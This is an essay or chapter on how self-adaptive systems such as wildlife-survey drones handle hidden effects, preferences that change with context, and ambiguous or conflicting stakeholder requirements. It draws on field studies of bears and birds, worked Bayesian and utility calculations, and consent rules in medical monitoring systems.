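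The aircrews could not have noticed the bears leaving, because their repeat flights came an average of 12.8 hours after the previous one. They counted 2 per cent more bears than before. Thirty-eight time-lapse cameras along ten streams detected 25 per cent fewer bears on the first day of a round of flights. The GPS collars showed no significant movement away from the streams, but only females wore them, and the hilltop observers had found that males were more likely to leave. All the equipment apparently worked, but only the hilltop observers watched the right bears often enough to see them leave and return.

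These two studies concern hidden effects rather than hidden preferences. The biologists measured how their aircraft affected the bears, but this did not settle how much disturbance is acceptable.

A self-adaptive system needs information about both its stakeholders' preferences and its own effects. For example, a conservation agency may allow a drone flight over a wetland to disturb at most 10 per cent of the herons. If the drone's software counts only the birds that take off, it may report 4 per cent on a day when another 30 per cent stayed on their nests with racing hearts. The software then has the agency's limit but cannot detect that the flight exceeded it. Without a limit from the agency, even a perfect count would not settle whether 34 per cent was too many.

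Hidden effects can also distort the preferences people express on an animal's behalf. A refuge manager on Kodiak who had seen only the repeat counts would have had no reason to ask for fewer flights. If the agency chose its 10 per cent because it believed that birds on their nests are calm, it might choose differently after seeing the heart rates.

Even a pulse is a proxy for something harder to measure. Deacy and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such stress responses reduce the bears' ability to survive and breed, and Schwieterman (2019) recounts in *Is droning on making life unbearable?* that captive bears got used to drones within weeks. Collecting the data also burdens the animals. Cooke, Thaker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Biologging and biotelemetry tools bridge behaviour and physiology* that an animal does not benefit from carrying an electronic tag. It has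 to endure handling, sometimes surgery, and then the device itself, for knowledge that may help other members of its species.

### Ten quiet flights

Badola, the field director at Corbett, also took the lack of any visible reaction as evidence against the claims about the cameras. If they were true, he asked The Independent, would people not have raised them with the administration? He said the cameras had been in use since 2006 and no villager had complained.

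A drone's software would have no sensor that detects whether villagers object to the drone, so the operator might use complaints as a proxy. How strongly a lack of complaints suggests that villagers don't object depends on how likely they would be to complain if they did.

The following numbers are invented, and for simplicity they treat a village as having a single view. Before the first flight, the operator puts the probability that the village objects at 0.30. She estimates that a village that objects will complain about any given flight with a probability of 10 per cent, and that a village that does not object will complain with a probability of 2 per cent, perhaps because somebody has mistaken the drone for a noisier one. The drone then makes ten trial flights and nobody complains. If the flights are independent, the probability of ten silent flights is 0.90¹⁰, or about 0.35, when the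 village objects, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, when it does not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the village objects:

(0.30 × 0.35) / (0.30 × 0.35 + 0.70 × 0.82) ≈ 0.15.

Ten quiet flights have halved the estimate. After 50, it would be 0.006, and the operator would be almost certain that the village did not mind.

If the residents cannot complain, because they do not know whose drone it is and have no number to call, they will be silent whether or not they object. Both probabilities in the calculation are then 1, and the estimate stays at 0.30 after ten flights or after 50.

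The operator often will not know which of these situations she is in. If she thinks the residents are equally likely to be able or unable to complain, whatever their view of the drone, ten flights without a complaint lower the estimate to about 0.24. But the residents' view and their ability to complain may be connected, because authorities that ignore a village's wishes may also neglect to give it a way of expressing them. Suppose a village that does not object has an 80 per cent chance of being able to complain, and a village that objects has only a 20 per cent chance. After ten flights without a complaint, the estimate is then very slightly higher than at the start, though it still rounds to 0.30.

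Badola and Simlai disagree about how freely villagers could complain. Badola says they could always have gone to his staff, the district administration or the police. Simlai told Mongabay India that if a woman from one of the region's marginalised communities complained to the forest department, it would first ask what she was doing in the forest. He adds that the residents have bigger problems than cameras, including tigers and the loss of their land. If Simlai is right, 18 years without a complaint are weak evidence that the women accept the cameras, though they would be good evidence in a place where complaining was easy and safe.

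Software that learns from complaints will learn mostly about the people who make them. Only residents with a telephone, free time and some confidence in officials shape the drone's behaviour, and people who complain strategically distort it further. Sandbrook and colleagues found no relationship between a country's level of poverty and the number of objections to camera traps, which is weak evidence against the idea that poorer people object less openly. But a comparison between countries cannot detect a difference between a landowner and a firewood collector in the same village.

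The drone's behavior biases the feedback further. If it avoids the village as a precaution, the residents have no flights to complain about, so the operator does not learn whether the precaution was necessary.

### The cost of asking

The operator could ask the residents. Computer scientists call this preference elicitation, and *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes two well-established kinds of question. A resident answers a value query with a number for how much an outcome is worth to her, and a comparison query by saying which of two outcomes is worth more. Comparisons are easier to answer. She can probably say whether she would rather have the drone at 50 metres at noon or at 100 metres at dusk, but she would struggle to give either option a utility such as 0.6. However, a single comparison does not show how strongly she prefers the option she chose.

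Every question takes up somebody's time, so a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the drone does. Suppose a direct route over the village scores 10 if the village does not object and −20 if it does, while a detour scores 2 in either case. If the probability of an objection is 0.30, the direct route has an expected score of 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 1, so the drone should take the detour. If the probability is 0.15, the direct route's expected score is 5.5, so the drone should take the direct route. The choice of route therefore depends on whether the operator was justified in counting ten quiet flights as evidence.

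The operator can calculate the value of a survey that would establish for certain whether the village objects. If she puts the probability of an objection at 0.30, she expects the survey to lead her to choose the direct route 70 per cent of the time and the detour 30 per cent, for an average of 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 2 = 7.6. Without the survey she gets 2, so the survey is worth 5.6. Its value falls to 3.3 at a probability of 0.15, and to about 0.1 at 0.006, the estimate after 50 flights without a complaint. An operator who mistakes an inability to complain for consent will therefore send the drone over the village and also see less and less reason to ask, which makes her less likely to discover the mistake.

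*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) applies this kind of reasoning to software that questions its user. (GAI stands for generalised additive independence, an assumption that lets the software build up a person's utility from small groups of features.) The software asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an outcome is worth more than a given amount. Before each question, it calculates how much the answer is expected to improve the final decision. Ideally it would plan the entire sequence of questions, weighing the burden on the user against the better decisions that might result, but this is very difficult to compute, so it plans only one question ahead.

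Several of the method's assumptions are weak outside the laboratory. It assumes that the user has a utility function she can report, but a resident may still be forming her view as she answers. It also requires a prior, and designers who have never heard of the singing will not include it among the features they ask about. Autili and colleagues add that the elicitation techniques they found in research on automated negotiation capture preferences in terms of price and leave out ethical ones. Designers could ask a villager what payment she would accept for a low flight over her garden, but a poor villager may name a small sum because she needs the money.

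The full survey of 200 contexts, with three options in each, would put 600 questions to every stakeholder. At ten seconds a question, that would take an hour and 40 minutes. The operator pays for the survey, but the residents give up their time for a drone that they may not want, and the calculation above includes that time only if somebody decides to add it.

### Watching people to learn what they mind

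The operator could spare residents the questions by having the drone observe them. Its camera might detect people going indoors, closing their shutters or covering their faces as the drone approaches. In Sandbrook and colleagues' survey, about a fifth of the researchers had at least one picture of somebody deliberately hiding their face from a camera.

However, the drone has to film faces to recognise a covered one. If residents dislike being filmed, the drone has to film them more to estimate their objection better, which harms most those who mind most. More flights or sharper images would improve the estimate but also be more intrusive. The conflict is milder with noise, because a microphone on the drone's landing pad could measure how loud the drone is without recording anybody's conversation.

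Sandbrook and colleagues observe that images, once they exist, tend to be used for purposes nobody had planned. Only 8.1 per cent of the camera-trap projects had set out to photograph people, yet 44.3 per cent of the researchers used pictures that showed people doing something illegal. A recording made to find out whether a woman minds the drone could likewise be used as evidence that she was gathering firewood in the wrong place, and if she suspects this, she will stay out of the drone's view.

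Simlai learned about the singing by talking to people for 14 months, longer than most conservation projects have. He says the projects' short timelines make consent a secondary concern. He answered "Yes, of course!" when a friend, worried about what would follow if Simlai took the matter to court, asked whether researchers would now have to get permission from villages and their assemblies.

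## Preferences that change with place, season and circumstance

A village assembly that permits drone flights in January may not mean its permission to cover a funeral in June. Autili and colleagues identify this dependence on context as the second source of ethical uncertainty, and suggest that the acceptable level of disturbance may vary with season, location, community sentiment and conservation priorities. It may vary because the facts change while people's values stay the same, because people give a value more weight in some circumstances than in others, or because they change their minds for good. The drone's software should respond differently in each case.

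### Facts, weights and changes of mind

The drone's utility function is again *U(a)* = *w*₁*Q(a)* − *w*₂*D(a)*, with a weight of 1 for data quality and 0.8 for disturbance. A flight at 60 metres, with quality 0.8 and disturbance 0.4, scores 0.48. A flight at 110 metres, with quality 0.5 and disturbance 0.1, scores 0.42, so the drone flies at 60 metres.

After the chicks hatch, the biologists estimate that each flight disturbs the birds 50% more than before. Disturbance rises to 0.6 for the low flight and 0.15 for the high one, and their scores become 0.32 and 0.38, so the drone flies high. Everyone still cares as much about keeping the birds calm, but doing so now requires more distance.

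The conservation agency could produce the same result without any change in the birds. It might decide that disturbance matters more while a declining colony has chicks, and raise its weight from 0.8 to 1.2. The original disturbance figures would then give the same scores as before, 0.32 and 0.38.

The drone climbs to 110 metres either way, so its behaviour does not show why it climbed. If the biologists later found that birds with chicks react no more strongly than other birds, a drone that climbed because of their estimate should come back down, but one that climbed because of the agency's decision should stay up. A change of weight requires the agency to supply a figure for each season and the software to recognise the season.

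Once the chicks have fledged, the drone can return to its old setting in both cases. It should not do so if people have changed their minds for good, which is often called preference drift. Suppose the residents accepted flights at 50 metres last year, but after a summer of them want 100 metres all year round. If the software records their complaints as a summer preference, it will resume the low flights in October. The software should replace the old preference instead, but a seasonal objection looks the same as a permanent one on the day of the first complaint, so somebody has to ask the residents which they mean.

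### A drone that counts raised heads

One way to handle context is to give the operator an adjustable threshold. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*, describe software that does this for drones filming zebras, giraffes and wild horses. Prey animals normally raise their heads from time to time to look for predators. As a drone approaches they do so more often, and eventually the herd may run. A pilot who is busy flying cannot watch every animal, so the software does the watching. One model finds the animals in each video frame, another labels what each is doing, and the program calculates a vigilance score:

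*S* = (animals with their heads up) / (animals detected).

If the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row, the operator sees a red indicator and hears a chime, then decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on. Kline and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.5 suited habituated herds (those used to people) near research stations, and about 0.2 suited naive herds. They used 0.3 in their own analysis.

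In a herd of four with one alert animal, the score is 0.25. This triggers the alarm at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.3, so an operator who mistakes a naive herd for an average one gets no alarm until a second animal becomes alert. With only four animals, the score can only change in steps of 0.25, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.45 have the same effect.

Small herds also expose some inconsistencies in the paper. According to the text, the alarm requires a score above the threshold, but in the pseudocode a score equal to the threshold is enough. A habituated herd of four would therefore need three alert animals to trigger the alarm under the text's rule, but only two under the pseudocode's. The text excludes any animal whose behaviour the classifier cannot label with confidence, while the pseudocode counts it as calm. If one of four animals is alert and another is unclear, the score is 0.33 according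 to the text and 0.25 according to the pseudocode, on opposite sides of the 0.3 threshold. A table of notation also defines the score in terms of running animals instead of those with raised heads, which would make it a measure of flight rather than an early warning.

Kline and colleagues tested the method on recordings of seven past missions with herds of up to nine animals. Pilots flew three of the missions manually, and in the other four the drone tracked the herd autonomously under supervision. The animals ran in four of the seven missions, and in each of these the score had first passed 0.3 between 22 and 91 seconds earlier (mean 51 seconds), which would have given an operator time to react. The warning's usefulness also depends on how often the score passes 0.3 in herds that never run, which can't be measured from the four missions in which the animals ran.

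The researchers then simulated an operator who pauses or retreats for five seconds at each alarm. Adverse behaviour fell from an average of 14 seconds per mission under manual piloting to 1 second, and the share of usable frames rose from 71.9 to 82.8 per cent. However, no drone responded to a live herd. Kline and colleagues accept that old recordings cannot show whether an earlier retreat would have kept the animals from running. The simulated missions were shorter, lasting about seven and a half minutes instead of twelve.

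The comparison with drones that track a herd but ignore its behaviour is even less certain. Adverse behaviour in those missions averaged 0.3 seconds in the text but 2 seconds in the results table. The simulated average when drones watched for raised heads was 1 second, so watching either slightly increased adverse behaviour or halved it. The totals also disagree, since averages of 14 seconds over three missions and 2 seconds over four add up to 50 seconds, but the paper separately reports 97 seconds of running. The warning times are more reliable because they come directly from the recordings.

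The threshold depends on both facts about the animals and the weight given to competing aims. Kline and colleagues mention that mothers with young are more vigilant even when nothing disturbs them. An operator who wants to avoid false alarms would therefore raise the threshold for them, but an agency that wants extra care around young animals would lower it. A single slider setting does not show which of these aims produced it.

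The engineers could store the two separately. Suppose that 10 per cent of an ordinary herd have their heads up when undisturbed, compared with 30 per cent of a herd of mothers and young. The agency allows a drone to add 20 percentage points to the ordinary figure but only 10 points near young. The thresholds are then 30 per cent for the ordinary herd and 40 per cent for the mothers and young. Anyone who saw only the thresholds would conclude that the agency cared less about the mothers and young, although it allows them less disturbance.

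The undisturbed state can be measured. For *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* (Velilla, Hijner and colleagues, 2025), observers watched Dutch seabird colonies for four to eight hours and found that on average between 1.1 and 8.8 per cent of the birds were in the air with no obvious cause. The researchers therefore counted a colony as disturbed only when a drone put more than 10 per cent of its birds in the air. This threshold separates normal from abnormal behaviour, but an agency could accept more or less disturbance.

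### Animals that get used to drones

Facts can also change permanently. Some of the researchers who had measured wild bears' heart rates under a drone later tested whether bears get used to drones (Ditmer, Werden and colleagues, 2019, *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*). They flew a quadcopter 15 metres above five captive bears with implanted heart monitors, five times a day, two days a week, for four weeks in spring. Every bear's heart rate rose by at least 41 beats a minute on at least one flight. By the third week, the average rise on the first flight of the day was below 10 beats a minute. After the four weeks, the team stopped flying for 118 days. When flights resumed in autumn, the bears were about as calm as they had been at the end of the spring flights.

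These bears already lived with visitors and lawnmowers, so wild bears may take longer to get used to the flights. The study also doesn't show that bears are equally tolerant in spring and autumn, because by autumn these bears had already experienced 40 flights. But it does suggest that an estimate of disturbance made in the first week of a project may soon be too high.

Animals can also become more sensitive to drones. *Assessing the disturbance potential of small unoccupied aircraft systems* refers to seal colonies in the United Kingdom where social context and earlier experience may have had this effect. Software that automatically lowered its estimate of disturbance with every flight would be wrong about these seals.

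Even where bears do habituate to drones, more flights may not be acceptable. Ditmer and colleagues warn that bears may become less wary of other dangers once they stop reacting to machine noise, and note that bears may use the sound of traffic to judge when a road is dangerous to cross. An agency could reasonably regard a bear that ignores drones as harmed. Its objection would then grow stronger as the bears became calmer, even though the disturbance score would be steadily improving.

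### When the most vulnerable animals react least

Season affects both how animals react and how much a reaction harms them. Laske, Garshelis and Iaizzo (2011), in *Monitoring the wild black bear's reaction to human and environmental stressors*, recorded the hearts of wild bears in Minnesota throughout the year. In the den, a bear's average daytime heart rate could fall to 8 beats a minute, and on some days the sensors registered no activity. Although the researchers tried to be very quiet when they approached one den on foot, the bear's heart and breathing sped up. After the December visits, heart rates stayed high for one or two days. The team also anaesthetised the bears on these visits, so the approach alone may not explain the whole effect, and the study did not test drones. Even so, a bear that lies still may be resting in July but using up energy in December that it cannot replace until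 spring.

Mulero-Pázmány, Jenni-Eiermann and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aircraft systems as a new source of disturbance for wildlife*, combined 36 published studies with 17 unpublished field campaigns. They found that breeding animals, mostly birds, let drones come closer before they fled or attacked than animals outside the breeding season did, probably because parents are reluctant to leave their young. The review still advises operators to minimise flights in the breeding season.

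Its pooled studies covered many species and methods, so the difference could have come from that variation. *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs* (Irigoin-Lovera, Luna and colleagues, 2019) compared breeding and non-breeding birds of the same species, using 507 test flights at 11 sites in Peru. When the drone was 5 to 30 metres up, cormorants and pelicans that were rearing chicks reacted less than those that were not breeding. Boobies reacted about the same whether they were rearing chicks or not breeding.

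A drone that infers disturbance from birds taking off, and uses the same limit all year, would therefore fly lowest over birds with chicks. Collecting data on more birds would not help, because the count is accurate but no longer indicates the same level of disturbance. Other signs may be more informative. Barnas, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating behavioral responses of nesting lesser snow geese to unmanned aircraft surveys*, watched 25 nests with hidden cameras and found that the geese rested less and scanned their surroundings more on days with drone surveys.

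*Stay close, but not too close* notes that harbour seals are less alert in the breeding season, so the same number of raised heads could mean a larger disturbance then than at other times.

"Breeding season" may also be too broad a category. According to *Drone Surveys Do Not Increase Colony-wide Flight Behaviour at Waterbird Nesting Sites*, waterbirds are most sensitive during egg-laying and early incubation. *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys* found no difference between stages of incubation among eiders up to day 17, but did not test the last stage, when the fasting birds have used up their fat. The software may need to track which week of nesting each colony is in, which can differ even between two colonies on the same island.

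### The same picture in different hands

Privacy depends on context in ways that are even harder for a drone to detect. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, called contextual integrity, passing on information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared or revealed the information. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist in confidence, but the doctor would violate her privacy if he told her employer the same thing.

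Suppose the drone photographs a resident in her garden at the edge of the wetland. She may not mind if a botanist uses the picture to map reeds and deletes it the next day, but she may object strongly if the operator gives it to a council officer looking for unauthorised garden sheds. The height, lens and picture are the same in both cases, so a preference such as "no lower than 100 metres near houses" doesn't capture her objection.

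Surveys suggest that people judge recordings by more than their content. In *Privacy Expectations and Preferences in an IoT World* (2017), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 1,007 people about situations in which devices collected data, varying the type of data, the place, the purpose and how long the data would be kept. People were more comfortable with collection in public places than in private ones, and more willing to consent when they thought the use was beneficial. The situations were hypothetical and did not concern wildlife drones, so people under a real flight path might answer differently.

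Location is the easiest of these conditions for a drone to measure. Autili and colleagues contrast residential areas with protected reserves to illustrate how expectations of privacy vary with it. But location can be a poor guide to those expectations. For the women at Corbett, the forest of a protected reserve was a refuge from the village, so a rule that relaxed privacy inside the reserve would have reduced their privacy where they most wanted it.

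The drone's sensors cannot detect who will receive its pictures. An operator can decide a year after the flight to share them with the police. To respect a preference about recipients, the system would have to attach the permitted uses to each picture and enforce them after landing, outside the loop that controls the flight.

Privacy norms can also change over time. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default, but allows that a new practice may be better if it serves the purposes of the setting. That is a stricter test than whether people have stopped complaining. Residents can get used to cameras, as the captive bears got used to drones, and their silence after a year of flights may show only that they have stopped noticing.

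### How the software gets the context wrong

An ordinary sensor error may put the drone a few metres from where it should be, but an error about context can make it apply an entirely different set of preferences. In the MAPE-K loop, the analysis step has to classify the drone's situation before the planning step can look up what people want in that situation.

The drone may encounter a situation that nobody listed. The engineers may have prepared for weddings, markets and school sports days, but not for a funeral. A classifier that has to choose among the listed events will label the funeral as one of them, perhaps a market, and the drone will apply the preferences for markets with no sign that anything is wrong. Adding an "unknown" category helps only if the classifier can distinguish a funeral from its examples of the listed events. Somebody also has to decide what the drone should do when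 it cannot determine which preferences apply.

Even a listed context may be hard to identify. To choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2, an operator has to know whether a herd is habituated. In *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues (2026) flew one or two drones over zebras at Ol Pejeta, a Kenyan conservancy that was also the site of one of Kline and colleagues' missions. The zebras there regularly see tourists in vehicles and hear aircraft, and other research teams may have flown drones over them in the preceding days. Afridi and colleagues do not know how far this exposure affected the reactions they recorded. If experimenters on the ground could not tell how used to drones the zebras were, software on a drone is unlikely to do better.

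Stored knowledge can become out of date. If the software equates the breeding season with April to July, it will be two weeks late in a warm year when the birds lay early. The agency's preference has not changed, so a model based on temperature or nest sightings could correct the dates. If the preference itself has changed, the software needs a new answer from the people who hold it. The engineers could give each preference an expiry date, but they would have to choose between asking people often and letting the software act on views those people may have abandoned.

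A rule-based system can handle more contexts by adding "unless" clauses, but these soon become difficult to check. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there are chicks or whether it is a holiday, combine into 1,024 possible contexts. The order of the clauses matters too. In the invented rule D1, the drone climbs near an occupied nest but departs if the birds leave their nests. Say that an engineer adds a sensible-looking exception at the end:

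```
UNLESS the colony is habituated
   IN WHICH CASE continue at 60 metres
```

Because later exceptions take priority, the drone will now stay at 60 metres over a habituated colony even while the birds are abandoning their nests. The engineer meant only to avoid an unnecessary climb. Moving the new clause before the one about fleeing birds fixes this case, but for every further exception, the engineer has to decide whether it should take priority over each clause already in the rule.

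### Switching back and forth

A system that changes its behaviour at a boundary may cross it repeatedly. In the earlier example of the herd of four, with the threshold at 0.3, the drone backs away when two animals raise their heads and the score rises to 0.5. When one of them lowers its head, the score drops to 0.25 and the drone returns. If the animal looks up again, the drone retreats again. This wastes battery, and the repeated changes in motor noise could also disturb the animals. Some researchers cited by Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues suspect that animals react to variation in noise as well as to its level.

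The usual engineering remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start a response and another to end it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 does not keep switching on and off around 19. The drone might retreat when the score exceeds 0.3 but return only when it falls below 0.2. In a herd of four, it would then return only when no animal had its head up.

A waiting period has a similar effect. In Kline and colleagues' simulation, flying resumes after the five-second retreat once the score has been below the threshold for five frames. At 30 frames a second, that is a sixth of a second, so one brief dip of a zebra's head could bring the drone back. Velilla and colleagues waited much longer in their experiments: after a flight disturbed a colony, they did not fly again until the birds had been settled for at least ten minutes.

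Hysteresis stops the drone from switching back and forth, but the engineers still have to decide where the boundary should be. It also makes the drone slower to react to a real change, so they have to choose which delay to accept. A drone that retreats quickly and returns slowly protects the animals better but collects less data than one that retreats slowly and returns quickly.

A further difficulty arises when people expect different things on either side of the boundary. Suppose the drone switches its camera off within 100 metres of the nearest house and on again only beyond 150 metres. A woman cutting reeds 120 metres from the houses is then in view of the camera when the drone arrives from the wetland, but not when it flies back out from the village. A thermostat can respond differently to 19 degrees depending on whether the room is warming or cooling without giving anyone reason to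 complain, but the woman could fairly ask why her privacy depends on which way the drone is flying.

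## Many stakeholders and several readings of one requirement

Even when the drone has correctly identified the place, season and occasion, people may disagree about what it should do. Autili and colleagues name the plurality and potential ambiguity of stakeholders' expectations as the third source of ethical uncertainty. They list the two together, but plurality means that people want different things, while ambiguity means that they accept the same words and interpret them differently.

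Plurality and ambiguity can each occur without the other. A conservation agency that wants the drone at 110 metres and biologists who want it at 60 disagree, but they understand each other. For ambiguity without plurality, suppose two wardens have signed an instruction to keep disturbance low, and both care only about how many young animals survive. One measures disturbance by counting the animals that react to the drone, and the other by timing their reactions. They may judge the same flight differently, even though each would adopt the other's method if it turned out to predict deaths better.

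An ambiguous phrase can also hide differences in what stakeholders expect. An agency and a group of biologists may both sign a promise to "avoid undue disturbance" because neither has asked what the other means by "undue".

### Three ways to keep disturbance low

Suppose the agency's instruction is "keep disturbance low", and the drone is about to survey a herd of 40 animals. The planning step has found three flight plans that would produce equally good pictures. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the forecasts of how the animals will react are exactly right.

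| Plan | Animals that react | Minutes each | Animal-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A warden who counts the animals that react will choose plan B, because only two do. A warden who adds up the time they spend reacting will choose plan C, which has the fewest animal-minutes. A warden who wants to spare the worst-affected animal will choose plan A, because no animal reacts for longer than a minute. All three are following the instruction, and better sensors would not resolve their disagreement, because the wardens already agree on the forecasts.

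The first warden can argue that every animal that reacts might set off the rest of the herd, the second that animals don't feed while they are reacting, and the third that eight minutes of running could separate a calf from its mother. If the wardens care only about survival, biologists can investigate which of these effects matters most. But the third warden may also think it is worse to frighten an animal for eight minutes than for one, even if the animal comes to no lasting harm. A study of survival rates would then give her no reason to change her mind.

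The engineers could stop using the word "disturbance" and call the three quantities "head count", "total time" and "longest reaction". Whether this would help depends on the kind of dispute the wardens are having. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with ordinary disputes, such as whether a picture is painted in oils or in tempera. The two sides disagree about the picture, but they assume that they agree on what counts as an oil painting. People who argue about whether the same picture is a work of art often don't agree on what counts as a work of art.

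Gallie called some concepts of this second kind essentially contested and gave seven conditions for them. People use the concept to credit somebody with an achievement. The achievement has several parts, people describe it differently depending on how much weight they give each part, and its description can change with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept. All sides trace the concept to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and their competition plausibly helps sustain or develop the original achievement.

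"Low disturbance" meets some of these conditions, since it has several parts that people weigh differently, but it has no revered exemplar. "Privacy" also lacks an obvious exemplar, but it comes closer because people tend to insist that their own reading is what privacy really is. Engineers can introduce the separate terms without settling whether either concept strictly qualifies. If the wardens accept the terms and start discussing which quantity to reduce, "disturbance" was merely ambiguous, and any remaining disagreement is about aims. If residents reject a similar glossary for "privacy" because they think it gives the name to the wrong thing, better definitions are unlikely to end the argument.

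### Four experts and a consent rule

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four researchers to review the rules for their care robot, and a small disagreement over interpretation arose. One rule has the robot share a patient's training or medical data with a person who asks for them. If the patient has not consented, or the person is not authorised, the robot must refuse and explain why.

De Sanctis and colleagues originally classified this exception as protecting the patient's autonomy. One expert objected that it reflected a legal requirement and did not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserved autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues followed the first expert, and their final table lists the exception as protecting the patient's privacy and giving the other person an explanation. The remaining expert pointed out that a principle might apply to the patient, the person asking or both,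 so the researchers added a note of whom each principle concerns.

The robot refuses to share the data under either interpretation. The experts had the rule about starting a training session reworked, and one of them added a rule for patients who complain during exercise. But they generally rated the rules as correct, and their reported disagreement over the consent rule was about the principle behind it. This suggests that ambiguity may be less of a worry, because people often agree on cases while disagreeing on principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such results incompletely theorised agreements and thinks that courts and legislatures rely on them all the time. Engineers could likewise collect the cases on which people agree without trying to settle the principles.

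The evidence from the care robot is weak, because all four experts worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC rules. Patients might not have accepted the rule so readily. But the reply is plausible, and it applies to the wardens too. If the planning step finds a fourth plan in which two animals react for one minute each, all three wardens will rate it at least as highly as A, B and C, so the drone can fly it without anyone deciding what "disturbance" means.

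The reply is weaker when the system meets cases nobody has considered. Suppose a new law lets the rehabilitation centre share patients' data with researchers without consent. Someone who regards the exception as a legal duty could now narrow it, but someone who regards it as protecting autonomy would want to keep it. Or suppose a patient consents while her son stands over her. The consent might be legally valid, but it would do little for her autonomy. A system that revises its rules while running will reach such cases sooner than one whose rules stay fixed.

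Cases that stakeholders agree on may also fit more than one principle. All three wardens would say that disturbance is low when one animal reacts for a minute, and high when 20 animals react for ten minutes each. Head count, total time and longest reaction are all consistent with both judgements. Software that learned from these two cases could therefore adopt any of the three measures, and its choice of plan A, B or C would depend on which one it adopted.

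### A patient who changes her mind

In some medical monitoring examples, either option could harm the people concerned. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* applies its method to a body sensor network, which collects a patient's vital signs, combines them in a central hub and looks for emergencies. The patient can consent to full or partial monitoring and change her choice later.

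Suppose the patient asks the system to stop monitoring her just after it has assessed her risk as high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, but another blocks the notification if she has also asked for privacy and has not consented to it. The paper describes this as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy and privacy. The patient's own wishes may also conflict, since she might want to be left alone but still want somebody to come if she collapses. Her request for privacy is also ambiguous, because she may want privacy from strangers but not from her daughter.

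Another conflict arises when consent changes during monitoring. When the system starts to track the patient's vital signs outdoors, one rule gives it 300 seconds to get the tracking running. A second rule forbids outdoor tracking once the system has applied a partial-consent profile. If the patient goes for a walk and switches to partial consent two minutes later, the controller cannot comply with both rules, and it blocks. The researchers found this conflict with a program that checks rules before deployment, so no patient experienced it.

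Two requirements engineers and the engineer responsible for the network then met to resolve it. Switching off the physical sensors would have compromised the system, and the network's engineer considered halting the monitoring unacceptable. They agreed that, under partial consent, the system should anonymise the data and change how it transmits them. They also removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

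A patient who has withdrawn part of her consent would therefore still have her vital signs recorded on her walk, but without her name. This may respect her decision if she meant that nobody should be able to identify her, but it does not if she meant that nobody should measure her. The meeting included no patient who could have said which she would mean. The solution may also make the other conflict worse, since a caregiver can do little with an alert that does not identify the patient.

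Putting the requirement into logic does not guarantee the intended reading either. In words, the goal in the paper is to restrict monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. The accompanying formula is

(ConsentStatus = Full ∧ *s* ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(*s*),

for every sensor *s*. This forbids the use of an unauthorised sensor when the patient's consent status is "full". When her consent is partial, the condition on the left is false and the formula forbids nothing, although this is when she would most need the restriction. Other rules might fill the gap. But a checker that worked from this formula alone would accept a system that ignored the sentence beside it.

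### Values without a common unit

Autili and colleagues oppose reducing privacy, fairness and sustainability to a single utility function. They call many conflicts between such values "incommensurable", a term philosophers use in several ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends reserving it for values that have no common unit of measurement. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. Chang points out that this was not a genuine example of incommensurability, because mathematicians later put both lengths on the scale of real numbers. Engineers' failure to find a common scale for two values may therefore not show that none exists.

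People can rank options without a common unit. A biologist may be sure that filming a funeral is worse than losing an hour of bird counts, without being able to say how many lost hours would be equally bad. Chang uses a separate term, "incomparability", for pairs that cannot be ranked at all, even as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* instead calls any two options "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good.

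The best-known example of such a pair comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, slightly higher pay would make the legal career the better one. But that seems wrong, because many people would still find the choice just as hard. Chang calls this the small improvement argument.

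At least three things could explain why the choice stays hard. One career may be better, although we do not know which. "Better" may be vague, as "bald" is, and careers this different may be borderline cases. Or, as Chang argues, the careers may be "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare, besides better, worse and equal. These explanations have different consequences for the drone. If two flights are on a par, either may be justified. If the operator doesn't know which is better, she has a reason to investigate.

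### What a weighted sum leaves out

In the earlier scoring example, the flight at 60 metres has a data quality of 0.8 and a disturbance of 0.4, and the flight at 110 metres has 0.5 and 0.1. If quality and disturbance both have a weight of 1, each flight scores 0.4. If the drone then gets a slightly better lens for high flights, the quality at 110 metres rises to 0.51, so that flight scores 0.41 and ranks first. A warden who judged neither flight better before may reasonably still do so, since the pictures are only a little sharper and the birds are no calmer.

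Changing the weights would not solve the problem, nor would any other way of calculating a single score for each flight. If neither flight is better, their scores have to be equal, and any improvement to one must then make it the winner.

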